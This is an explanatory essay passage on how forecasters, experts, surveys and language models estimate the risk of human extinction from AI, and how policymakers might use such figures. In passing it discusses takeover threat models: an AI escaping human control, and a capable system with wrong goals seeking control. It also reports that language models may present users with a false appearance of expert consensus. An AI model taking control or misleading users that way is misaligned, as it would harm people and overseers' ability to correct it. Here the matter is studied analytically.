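Seed questions are useful only if experts who do well on them are more likely to do well on the real question. In 2018, 20 experts answered 16 seed questions for a study of ice sheets. The future of the ice is uncertain, but scientists have measured how ice sheets behave, so a glaciologist's answers about past measurements are some evidence of how well she understands the ice.

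An analyst could test experts' judgement about extinction caused by AI by asking them to forecast next year's AI test scores, the price of computer chips or the number of reported accidents. An expert could answer all of these well without knowing whether an AI that had escaped human control would kill everyone. Checking whether people who forecast chip prices well also forecast extinction well would require a group of forecasters with known results on both.

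Very small probabilities make the problem worse. Cooke's questions test whether an expert's 5% and 95% values are about right, but an expert who passes could still be wrong by a factor of a hundred about what happens one time in a thousand. Suppose an expert gives each of 3,000 independent events a probability of 0.1%, and none of them happens. By the rule of three, that is barely enough evidence to suggest her figure is too high.

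There may be no experts of the right kind. Colson and Cooke think the ideal subject for elicitation is something measurable in principle but not in practice, such as the toxicity of a new substance in humans. They also cite Morgan's 2014 article, *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, for its warning that nobody may have predictive expertise when an outcome depends heavily on how people behave. An AI researcher knows a lot about how companies train AI systems, but the risk from those systems also depends on what governments, companies and the systems themselves will do in situations nobody has yet seen.

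### The 2022 tournament

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) acknowledges that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to this subject, because feedback comes slowly and it is hard to find short-range questions that stand in for the long-range ones. Later that year the Forecasting Research Institute, where Karger and Tetlock worked on the problem, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which was designed to get around these problems.

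From June to October 2022, 169 people took part, roughly half superforecasters and half specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biology or other relevant fields. Hadshar, in a summary written with the institute, describes four stages in which participants made forecasts alone, then refined their forecasts and reasons in teams. The organisers paid for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. The organisers could check short-range forecasts against events, but for anything after 2030 they used **reciprocal scoring**, which rewards forecasters for predicting the other participants' forecasts.

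A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. The table gives the median probabilities that AI would cause each.

| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
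| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts' median estimate for extinction by 2100 is eight times the superforecasters', and individual estimates differed even more. A quarter of the AI experts said 0.25% or less, and a quarter said 12% or more. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* notes that the two groups mostly agreed on questions with clear past data, such as global warming or how often the World Health Organization would declare an emergency, but disagreed about things that had never happened.

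Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of argument. They think this would be puzzling if the participants had been carefully weighing evidence by Bayes' rule, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, and do so more freely when no result will ever prove them wrong. The forecasts of the people most worried about AI support this explanation, because they were extreme for the distant future but not for the near future.

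The format may also have been to blame. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried than most, complained that the organisers spread the discussion over 59 questions and that he met nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. In the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, another participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on one forecast and then waiting a week or more for a reply. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The 3% estimate therefore came from a particular set of specialists, and a different invitation list might have produced another number.

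We can't use reciprocal scoring to decide which side to believe either. The fifth of superforecasters who best predicted other people's answers gave a median estimate of 0.088% for extinction by 2100, and the top fifth of experts gave 0.24%. If skill at predicting people's answers correlates with skill at predicting the future, this favours the lower figures. But the superforecasters scored better than the experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, with whom many of them had been discussing forecasts for years.

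A separate survey of the public gave another reason for caution. When the researchers asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages, estimates of extinction risk fell by about six orders of magnitude. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on experts and superforecasters, who are more used to such numbers, but even a factor a thousand times smaller would change their answers a thousandfold.

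### Scoring the forecasters

By mid-2025 the organisers knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate, and that both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did no better than a rule that assumed nothing would change or one that extended the current trend, much as clinicians rarely beat a formula. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's forecast and perhaps slightly more accurate than assuming no change, but it didn't beat extending the trend.

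The simple rules did well partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The forecasters underestimated progress in AI. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3% and the experts 8.6%. Across this and three other tests of AI, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7% and the experts 24.6%. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology. The experts' median forecast was that machines would remove 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual amount was about 10,000.

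By Bayes' rule, the Olympiad result alone favours the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters' by 8.6/2.3, or nearly four to one. This does not establish that the experts are also more likely to be right about extinction, because fast progress is only part of the argument for danger. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. The median superforecaster who answered raised their estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the median expert from 2% to 6%. The gap shrank only from about ninefold to sixfold, so most of the disagreement must be about what happens once such systems exist, and none of the 38 questions tested that.

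The organisers also checked whether forecasters' accuracy was correlated with their views about the long-term risks, and found no significant correlation for any risk. The accuracy results therefore give a planner almost no reason to side with either the calmer or the more worried forecasters, although 38 questions are too few to rule out a modest connection. The next large group of answers is due in 2030.

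### Panels in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing group called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives results from May and June 2026. The median expert put the chance that an AI catastrophe kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. Rapid progress means AI that matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. Asking for a forecast under each scenario separates disagreement about how fast AI will progress from disagreement about how dangerous it would be.

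The panel also estimated the probability of a smaller AI-driven event, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster said 70%. If such events occur, forecasters will learn from how well people contain them, as they would from the trillion-dollar disaster in Carlsmith's argument.

Even professional pollsters can misreport what they asked. According to a summary of *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, one of the panel's reports presented a figure as the experts' probability of rapid progress, when the question had asked what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid" in 2030. An expert who is sure that progress will be moderate, but expects a quarter of her colleagues to call it rapid, would answer 25%, although her own probability of rapid progress is zero.

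The choice of respondents can matter more than the wording of the question. In February 2026, the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* asked 59 people attending a meeting on existential risk for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The question covered more than extinction, which one respondent put below 10%. People who think the risk is 0.1% seldom make a career of preventing it, so they were unlikely to be at the meeting. The published summary includes a similar warning.

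### Would a longer record reveal an exaggerator?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no realistic number of forecasting questions would be enough to show that a forecaster overestimates small risks.

They imagine two forecasters. F knows the true probability of every event and states it. G does the same but never goes below 1%, so she says 1% even if the truth is one in a million. Each receives the **logarithmic score**, which is the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. A perfect score is zero. If G says 1% and the event doesn't happen, she scores ln 0.99, or about −0.01. If it does happen, she scores ln 0.01, or about −4.6.

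Narayanan and Kapoor assume that true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that F and G forecast different events. They find that F and G must each make on the order of a hundred million forecasts before F has a 95% chance of getting the better average score.

We can check this. Only one event in a hundred has a true probability below 1%, so G's habit rarely matters. Averaged over all events, it costs her about 0.01²/4, or 0.000025, per forecast. Luck makes the score on a single event vary with a standard deviation of about 0.5, and it affects both forecasters separately. The number of forecasts required is therefore

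1.645² × (0.5² + 0.5²) / 0.000025² ≈ 2 billion,

where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that gives a 95% chance. Narayanan and Kapoor left out the constants in their estimate, so on their own assumptions they were too generous.

The assumptions are easy to improve on, however. If F and G forecast the same events, they have the same luck on most of them, and their scores differ only when the true probability is below 1%. If the organiser also leaves out all the likelier events, the test becomes far shorter:

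| Design of the test | Forecasts needed from each |
|---|---|
| Different events of every probability | about 2 billion |
| The same events of every probability | about 100,000 |
| The same events, all with true probabilities below 1% | about 1,000 |

If the true probabilities are all close to zero, G's 1% estimates will look too high after 300 events, because about three of those events should have happened. So we can, in principle, detect exaggeration of small risks. Distinguishing the experts' 3% estimate from the superforecasters' 0.38% would take only about a hundred comparable events. The chance that none of the hundred happens is about 5% if each has a 3% probability, and 68% if each has a 0.38% probability.

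It is hard to find a hundred events comparable to extinction by AI. An organiser could collect a thousand unlikely coups, bank failures and dam bursts, but they would test only G's judgement of coups, banks and dams. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point with an excellent election forecaster who then predicts, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody should believe her, however many elections she has predicted correctly. This objection is stronger than the one about a hundred million forecasts, and it doesn't depend on any assumption about scores.

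They also suspect that the scoring rule pushes forecasts up. A forecaster who says zero and is wrong scores minus infinity, so someone with a range of estimates in mind may report the higher end to be safe. But a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting her actual credence, not the top of her range. If she thinks the risk is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%, her credence is the average, 5.05%.

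### Pooling

The same two numbers are harder to combine when they come from two people. If one expert says 10% and another says 0.1%, the ordinary average is again 5.05%. The geometric mean of the odds gives a much lower answer. Odds of 10% are 1 to 9 and odds of 0.1% are 1 to 999, so the pooled odds are

√(1/9 × 1/999) ≈ 1/95,

which is a probability of about 1%.

As with reference classes, the choice of mean depends on whether one of the experts is right or both are giving noisy estimates of the same risk. Williams and colleagues preferred the arithmetic mean partly because a single estimate of zero makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other experts say. This would have happened with the 2022 tournament's forecasts of extinction by AI, seven of which were exactly zero.

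Many surveys report the median, which is unaffected by how far the highest and lowest answers are from the rest. The next table pools the answers of five imaginary experts who say 0.001%, 0.1%, 1%, 3% and 30%, and then changes one answer at a time.

| | Ordinary average | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 6.8% | 1% | 0.42% |
| Lowest answer becomes one in a billion | 6.8% | 1% | 0.07% |
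| Highest answer becomes 90% | 18.8% | 1% | 0.77% |

The average depends mostly on the most worried expert, and the geometric mean is easily pulled down by the least worried one. Extreme answers barely change the median, which is useful if those answers are careless but a fault if the person who says 90% has noticed something the others missed. On questions with known answers, an organiser can try each rule for combining answers and keep the one that scores best. The tournament's medians did well on the 38 resolved questions, but that doesn't show which rule is best for a risk that could be anywhere between one in a million and one in three.

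All three rules also fail to account for where the opinions came from. Suppose two analysts start from a base rate of 10%, and each finds independent evidence that lowers her estimate to 3%. Someone who learns of both pieces of evidence should go below 3%, to about 0.9% by Bayes' rule. If both analysts relied on the same article, the right answer is still 3%. Every kind of average gives 3% in both cases, so an analyst has to find out how the experts reached their estimates before deciding how much weight to give their agreement.

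### Two hundred and forty-one language models

The most striking agreement so far comes from AI systems. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The question came from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, and he put it to each model five times at every reasoning setting the model offered.

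| | Median | Middle 90% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers | 5% | 0% to 70% |
| 241 language models | 10% | 3.5% to 15.8% |

The similarity of the models' answers is weaker evidence than similar results from 241 scientists who had measured something separately. Developers train language models on much of the same text, including news of earlier surveys, and then adjust their behaviour in similar ways. In 18% of their explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements, and that AI systems may give users the impression of a consensus that doesn't exist among people.

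The number of models makes little difference if they share their errors. For judges whose errors all have the same correlation r with one another, n of them are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. If r is 0.5, the 241 models are worth about two. Their narrow spread doesn't reveal the shared part of the error, because a mistake that every model has learned from the same sources moves all the answers together. The models would agree just as closely if those sources were wrong by a factor of a hundred.

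Some of the variation is harder to explain as copying. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, rising from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. More capable models may represent AI's abilities more accurately, or they may reflect more of what worried people have written about AI. Newer models agreed more closely with one another but gave no higher estimates than older ones.

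Kauk suggests training a model on data that excludes published estimates and checking whether it still produces the same figure. An estimate of 0.1% would be good evidence that the other models had been repeating estimates in their training data. If the estimate were still 10%, the model would at least not have copied it, and someone could then ask for its reasons and examine them like anyone else's.

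## Reporting an unverifiable estimate and deciding with it

Nobody will know before 2100, and perhaps not even then, whether the superforecasters' 0.38% or the AI experts' 3% was the better estimate of the probability of extinction by AI. Governments have to decide much sooner whether to restrict AI, pay for precautions or do nothing. Should a figure that nobody can check influence those decisions?

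### The case for ignoring the figures

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that policymakers should not rely on these estimates. They think a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic, and that all three fail for extinction by AI.

An inductive estimate relies on similar past cases, and they find none similar enough. A deductive estimate relies on a model that both sides trust. In their example, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds. He can be so precise because he has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel. The man doesn't know which bust holds it, but his behaviour is otherwise predictable. Nobody has a comparable model of how companies, governments and future AI systems will behave. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power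 AGI would need by assuming that it must perform about as many calculations as a human brain. Even if their estimate is right, it doesn't help us estimate the chance of losing control of AGI.

The third kind of estimate is subjective, meaning it rests on the forecaster's own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor object that a judgement also needs evidence, and that calling it subjective merely excuses the forecaster from explaining it. A good forecasting record might make up for the missing explanation, but they don't think skill at predicting elections carries over to predicting extinction.

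Narayanan and Kapoor add that a government owes people a reason when it restricts their freedom, unlike someone who publishes odds for a horse race. It shouldn't restrict them on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If it banned companies from releasing AI models for anyone to download, the companies and their users would lose out, and they could fairly ask for a better reason than a panel's median answer. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to such forecasts as academic work or as a guide to private decisions.

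One can accept all this and still support the ban, because a government can give reasons other than probabilities. Congress, for example, created the terrorism insurance backstop without agreeing on how likely another attack was.

The political premise also depends on who has to justify themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden on people who want restrictions, so they examine why forecasters might overestimate the risk but not why they might underestimate it. Someone who thinks AI companies are endangering everyone else will answer that the companies should have to justify themselves first. A better estimate wouldn't resolve this disagreement, because it is about political morality.

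### Why state a number at all?

Defenders of forecasting reply that officials who refuse to give a probability still have a belief about the risk, and that calling the risk "negligible" is an estimate too vague to show what they believe. When 23 NATO officers gave percentages for phrases such as "probable" and "little chance", their answers varied widely.

People can also misread numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, considered herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They would reserve that label for people whose figure was about a thousand times lower. But because Khan gave a number, readers can at least see that they disagree with her about what counts as optimism.

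Numbers can also reveal that a person's beliefs don't fit together. Imagine a sceptic who puts the chance of extinction by AI at one in a million. She gives a 1% chance to an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day, and says that if it happened she would raise her estimate of extinction to one in a thousand. By Bayes' rule she can't. Even if extinction were certain to follow such an attack and never came without one, her new probability would be

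0.000001 / 0.01 = 0.0001,

or one in 10,000. If she really would go to one in a thousand, then either her present estimate of extinction should be at least one in 100,000 or she should think the attack much less likely. She would never have noticed the problem if she had only said "negligible" and "unlikely".

Defenders also argue that numbers make forecasters accountable. On 15 December 2021, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. This rose to 45% by late January and 70% on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. Anyone could follow these forecasts and score them afterwards. Forecasters of extinction can be scored only on intermediate steps, such as how fast AI improves, and so far neither the calm nor the worried forecasters have been more accurate on those.

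Unreliability also counts against low estimates. If no method can support an estimate of 10%, none can support an estimate of one in a million. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. A reader commenting on the paper asked how they could be confident of this. They partly avoid the objection by recommending policies that are "compatible with a range of possible estimates" and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The reader replied that the policies should also be good if the risk turns out to be high.

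### What the forecast is for

Harford asks what people hope to achieve by exchanging these figures. Some forecasts are small talk, and others are meant to attract attention or build a reputation. In the early twentieth century, Roger Babson, one of the first economic forecasters, tried to apply Newton's ideas to the economy. Although this didn't work especially well, he advertised his successes heavily and effectively.

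Even an accurate forecast may not help anyone decide what to do. Harford repeats a story from the strategist Kees van der Heijden about a maker of mainframe computers whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power, but hadn't thought seriously about whether people would get it from mainframes or from laptops and games consoles. Similarly, a government that knew the risk from AI was exactly 3% still wouldn't know whether to protect power grids, biology laboratories or the AI companies' own computers. Harford sees more promise in the AIRO project's forecasts of smaller AI disasters, starting at losses of a billion pounds or a thousand lives, because people can observe these and may learn something from them about larger ones.

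In *The Doom Franchise*, Recht (2026) objects on political grounds. He draws on Sheila Jasanoff, who calls mathematical risk assessments "technologies of hubris" because they are supposed to control uncertainty by quantifying it. Once experts have turned a question into a technical one, other people no longer get a say, even though the decision affects their lives and depends on their values. He also cites Daniel Sarewitz's argument that more science rarely ends a political dispute, since scientists who disagree can always ask for another experiment.

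This fairly describes what happens when an expert announces "10%" without explanation, but it fits less well when the expert publishes the steps behind the number. Carlsmith's six premises gave outsiders specific claims to dispute, and several outsiders did so. An expert who says there is nothing to worry about, and gives no reasons, excludes people just as much as one who gives only a number.

### One number or a range

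In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished **risk**, where people know or can measure the probabilities, from **uncertainty**, where they can't. A motor insurer faces risk, while someone launching a new kind of product faces uncertainty. Knight argued that firms can insure against measurable risks, so their owners earn profit for bearing uncertainty. If extinction by AI is uncertain in Knight's sense, giving it a single probability may be a mistake.

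Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed the betting view of credence, which leaves little room for the distinction. A person has to buy, sell or decline at whatever price somebody quotes for a ticket that pays out if a claim is true. If her choices are consistent, they determine a single number, called a sharp credence.

The philosopher James Joyce thinks a single probability leaves out how much evidence supports it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) explains his point with two coins. One is known to be fair, and about half of a hundred tosses have come up heads. The other has an unknown bias and has never been tossed. Someone who uses single probabilities may well give heads 50% for both coins, although she has much better evidence about the first. Joyce would keep 50% for the first coin and give the second a range from 0 to 100%. Such a range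 is like a committee whose members each hold a different single probability that the evidence doesn't rule out.

Many people do treat the two kinds of case differently. Suppose an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 others that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. People often prefer a bet on red to a bet on blue, which suggests that they think red more likely. But they also prefer a bet on "blue or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow", which suggests that they think blue more likely than red. No single set of probabilities fits both choices. A range does, if people also dislike bets with unknown chances, since the chance of red is exactly 1/3 while the chance of blue could be anything from 0 to 2/3. (Another explanation is that people suspect whoever offers the bet of having rigged the urn.)

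Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that ranges lead to bad choices. He imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. How likely is the next object to be toothpaste? It is tempting to answer with a range, such as 10% to 80%. Elga then offers two bets, one straight after the other, having announced both in advance:

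| | If the claim is true | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
| Bet B | Win $15 | Lose $10 |

Anyone who takes both bets is certain to gain 5 dollars. A person with a sharp credence will want bet A if her credence is below 60% and bet B if it is above 40%, so she always takes at least one. For someone whose credence ranges from 10% to 80%, each bet is favorable at one end of the range and unfavorable at the other. Many of the rules philosophers have proposed for such people would let her refuse both bets and lose the certain gain. She could avoid this by betting as if her credence were 45%, the middle of her range. But she would then have to value a ticket that pays 100 dollars if the event happens at exactly 45 dollars, which is no easier to justify than an exact credence.

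Two years later, Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, accepted that one existing rule escapes his argument. It tells people to work out each option's expected result at whichever end of the range is worse for that option, then choose the option with the best result. A person who follows it can foresee that if she takes bet A, she will also take bet B, because the two together guarantee her 5 dollars. If she refuses bet A, she will also refuse bet B, which alone has an expected loss of 7.50 dollars at the 10% end, and she will gain nothing. She therefore takes both. The rule's drawback is that it sometimes requires people to pay to avoid learning something relevant. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply more directly that Elga assumes too much about rationality, and that a person with a range can make reasonable sequences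 of decisions.

Elga's argument is about what a perfectly rational person believes, and it doesn't show that she should publish only one number. Her readers have their own priors, and they need to know whether she would still estimate 5% after another week's thought. A range gives them more information about this, but it has two practical drawbacks.

A scoring rule is strictly proper if forecasters can expect their best score only by reporting exactly what they believe. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016), in *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, use a proof that no such rule exists for imprecise probabilities. Tournaments that use strictly proper rules therefore have to ask for single numbers.

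The other drawback is that a range can be too wide to learn from. Suppose new evidence is four times as likely if AI is going to cause extinction as it is otherwise. A range of 0.1% to 10% becomes roughly 0.4% to 31%, but a range of 0 to 100% stays the same, however much evidence of this kind arrives. Evidence can't change the opinion of someone who says the risk could be anything, so she should at least leave out the values she isn't prepared to defend.

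### A worked decision

Whether a wide range is good enough depends on the decision. Suppose a precaution costs c and halves the probability p of a disaster that would cause a loss L. Its expected benefit is p × L / 2, so it is worth buying if

p × L / 2 > c, or p > 2c / L.

Take an estimate of 0.1% to 10%, which spans a factor of a hundred:

| Size of the loss | Precaution pays if p is above | What the range implies |
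|---|---|---|
| 10 times the cost | 20% | Don't buy it |
| 1,000 times the cost | 0.2% | Undecided |
| 10,000 times the cost | 0.02% | Buy it |

In the top and bottom rows, everyone on the imaginary committee votes the same way, so a more precise estimate would be a waste of money. In the middle row, research is worth paying for only if it could show whether the risk is above or below 0.2%. Determining whether it is 3% or 10% wouldn't affect the decision.

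If the government has to decide before anyone finds out, the philosophers' rules can lead to different choices. Someone with a sharp credence averages the possible risks, so if she thinks the risk is either 0.1% or 10%, she should buy the precaution as long as she gives 10% a weight of more than about 1%. Elga's surviving rule also favours buying, because the worst expected loss is 100c without the precaution and 51c with it. A rule that permits whatever is best at either end of the range would allow buying or not buying.

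Extinction would be so large a loss that the threshold is usually very low. If we value each of 8 billion lives at 10 million dollars, a precaution that costs 10 trillion dollars and halves the risk is worth buying at any probability above 0.025%. The superforecasters' 0.38% is about fifteen times that, so on these assumptions the precaution is worth buying whether they or the experts are right. Narayanan and Kapoor regard conclusions like this as a warning. Even a 1% risk of catastrophe seems to justify stopping AI development, so they think it would be very unwise to rely on a figure with so little evidence behind it.

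Some people count all the future lives that extinction would prevent, which can make L practically infinite. The threshold then falls to zero, so any possibility of extinction, however remote, outweighs everything else, and the probability estimate no longer affects the decision. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal happiness is worth more than anything they would give up in this life.

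The threshold also depends on the assumption that the precaution halves the risk. If a precaution costs a ten-thousandth of the possible loss but cuts the risk by only a twentieth, the threshold is 0.2% instead of 0.02%, and the decision is no longer settled. A precaution can also backfire. Narayanan and Kapoor think restricting AI development would probably raise the risk. If it raised the risk by a tenth, then with a loss of 1,000c and a probability of 10%, the restriction would cost c and add another 10c of expected losses. The people most worried about AI would then have the most reason to oppose the restriction. Much of the argument over AI policy may be about what the policies would do, which a p(doom) doesn't measure.

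Another reader of the essay noticed a related difficulty. An astronomer can calculate the risk from an asteroid if nobody tries to deflect it, and then see how much an attempt would help. A similar "no precautions" baseline is hard to define for AI. Customers won't pay for a product that ignores instructions, so companies try to make their systems controllable anyway.

Narayanan and Kapoor's advice also fits the formula. If a policy has side benefits worth b, the threshold becomes 2(c − b)/L, so a policy whose side benefits exceed its cost is worth adopting at any probability. Better security for hospital computers might be an example, since it also stops ordinary criminals. This is a strong reason to start with such policies. But a government that adopts only these policies is still relying on an estimate, because rejecting every precaution with a net cost is right only if the risk is below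 the threshold for each of them.

### The casino and the jungle

In *From the casino to the jungle* (2009), Sven Ove Hansson, a philosopher who studies risk, warns against trusting calculations like these too far. A gambler at a roulette table knows the probabilities, but someone deciding whether to enter an unexplored jungle doesn't, and may not even know what the dangers are. Hansson uses the term "tuxedo fallacy" for treating the jungle as if it were the casino. The worked decision above comes close to this fallacy because it takes the size of the loss and the effect of the precaution as given.

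Hansson thinks traditional engineering often handles uncertainty better than probabilistic risk analysis does. If a crane has to lift 10 tonnes, an engineer may choose a cable that can hold 50. The margin protects against rust, bad steel and causes of failure nobody thought of, without anyone having to estimate their probabilities. Independent barriers work similarly. He still considers risk analysis useful, as long as people don't ignore dangers they can't quantify.

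His advice is easier to follow for cranes than for AI. Engineers know roughly how large a margin a crane cable needs because many cables have broken, but nobody knows what would count as a fivefold margin for an AI system more capable than the people supervising it. Several barriers are still better than one, although they help much less if one fault can disable them all, as reactor engineers learned from their backup generators.

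People who give up on probabilities may fall into a different mistake, which is to argue from the mere possibility of a disaster. AI might kill everyone, so we should stop. But stopping might also leave the world without a cure for the next plague, and that might kill everyone too. Hansson (2011), in *Coping with the unpredictable effects of future technologies*, proposes five steps for dealing with such arguments:

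1. Look for possibilities that point the other way.
2. Use science to refute some of them or make them more specific.
3. Test for symmetry, by asking whether the action could just as easily have the opposite effect, and whether the harm could just as easily happen without it.
4. Judge how serious the remaining possibilities are. A danger deserves more attention if it is new, has no limit in space or time, or interferes with complex systems.
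5. Imagine looking back from each possible future, and choose a course of action that would be defensible in all of them.

Extinction by AI easily passes the fourth step, since it would be new, unlimited and the result of interfering with nearly every system people depend on. The third step is harder to pass. A plague might kill everyone whether or not AI exists, so people who fear AI need a reason to think it more dangerous than the disasters it might prevent. Their reason is that a capable system with the wrong goals would have a motive to take control, and we have to judge by argument whether that is good enough. *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* makes the same point about nanotechnology, arguing that when specific knowledge is scarce, more depends on the structure and validity of the arguments, which philosophers are trained to examine.

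### A form for reporting an estimate

Narayanan and Kapoor ask forecasters to explain the process and evidence behind every figure, so that policymakers can judge whether the justification is good enough. Five entries cover most of what a reader needs, and the right-hand column shows them for Carlsmith's 2021 estimate.

| Entry | What to write | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Event and horizon | The exact outcome, its severity, the deadline and any condition | AI systems permanently take power from nearly all of humanity by 2070, and this is an existential catastrophe |
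| Source of each input | Whether it is a count, the output of a model or somebody's judgement | Judgement for all six premises, helped by published forecasts for the first |
| Range | The lowest and highest figures the author would defend | About 0.1% to 40%, with a central figure of 5% |
| Strongest rival method | The best different approach, and its answer | Reference classes, which gave 0.03% to 3.75% for extinction within fifty years, depending on the kind of average |
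| What would change it | A possible observation, and which input it would move | If people contained a trillion-dollar AI disaster, the 40% for disempowerment should fall |

The first entry prevents a common misunderstanding. More than 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus together gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. The question defines this momentous-sounding event by results in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the 96% for that reason, but they don't think exam results help a government much in deciding what to do.

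The second entry shows the reader how much of an estimate is data. For the laboratory-made influenza pandemic, it would include four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, which anyone can look up. The fourth entry stops an author from presenting one method as the only one. If the rival method measures a slightly different event, as it does here, the author has to state that in the entry.

The last entry is the hardest to fill in honestly. If an author can't think of anything short of the catastrophe itself that would change the figure, they should write that down. Readers will then know that the figure is a prior and that waiting for more evidence won't improve it.
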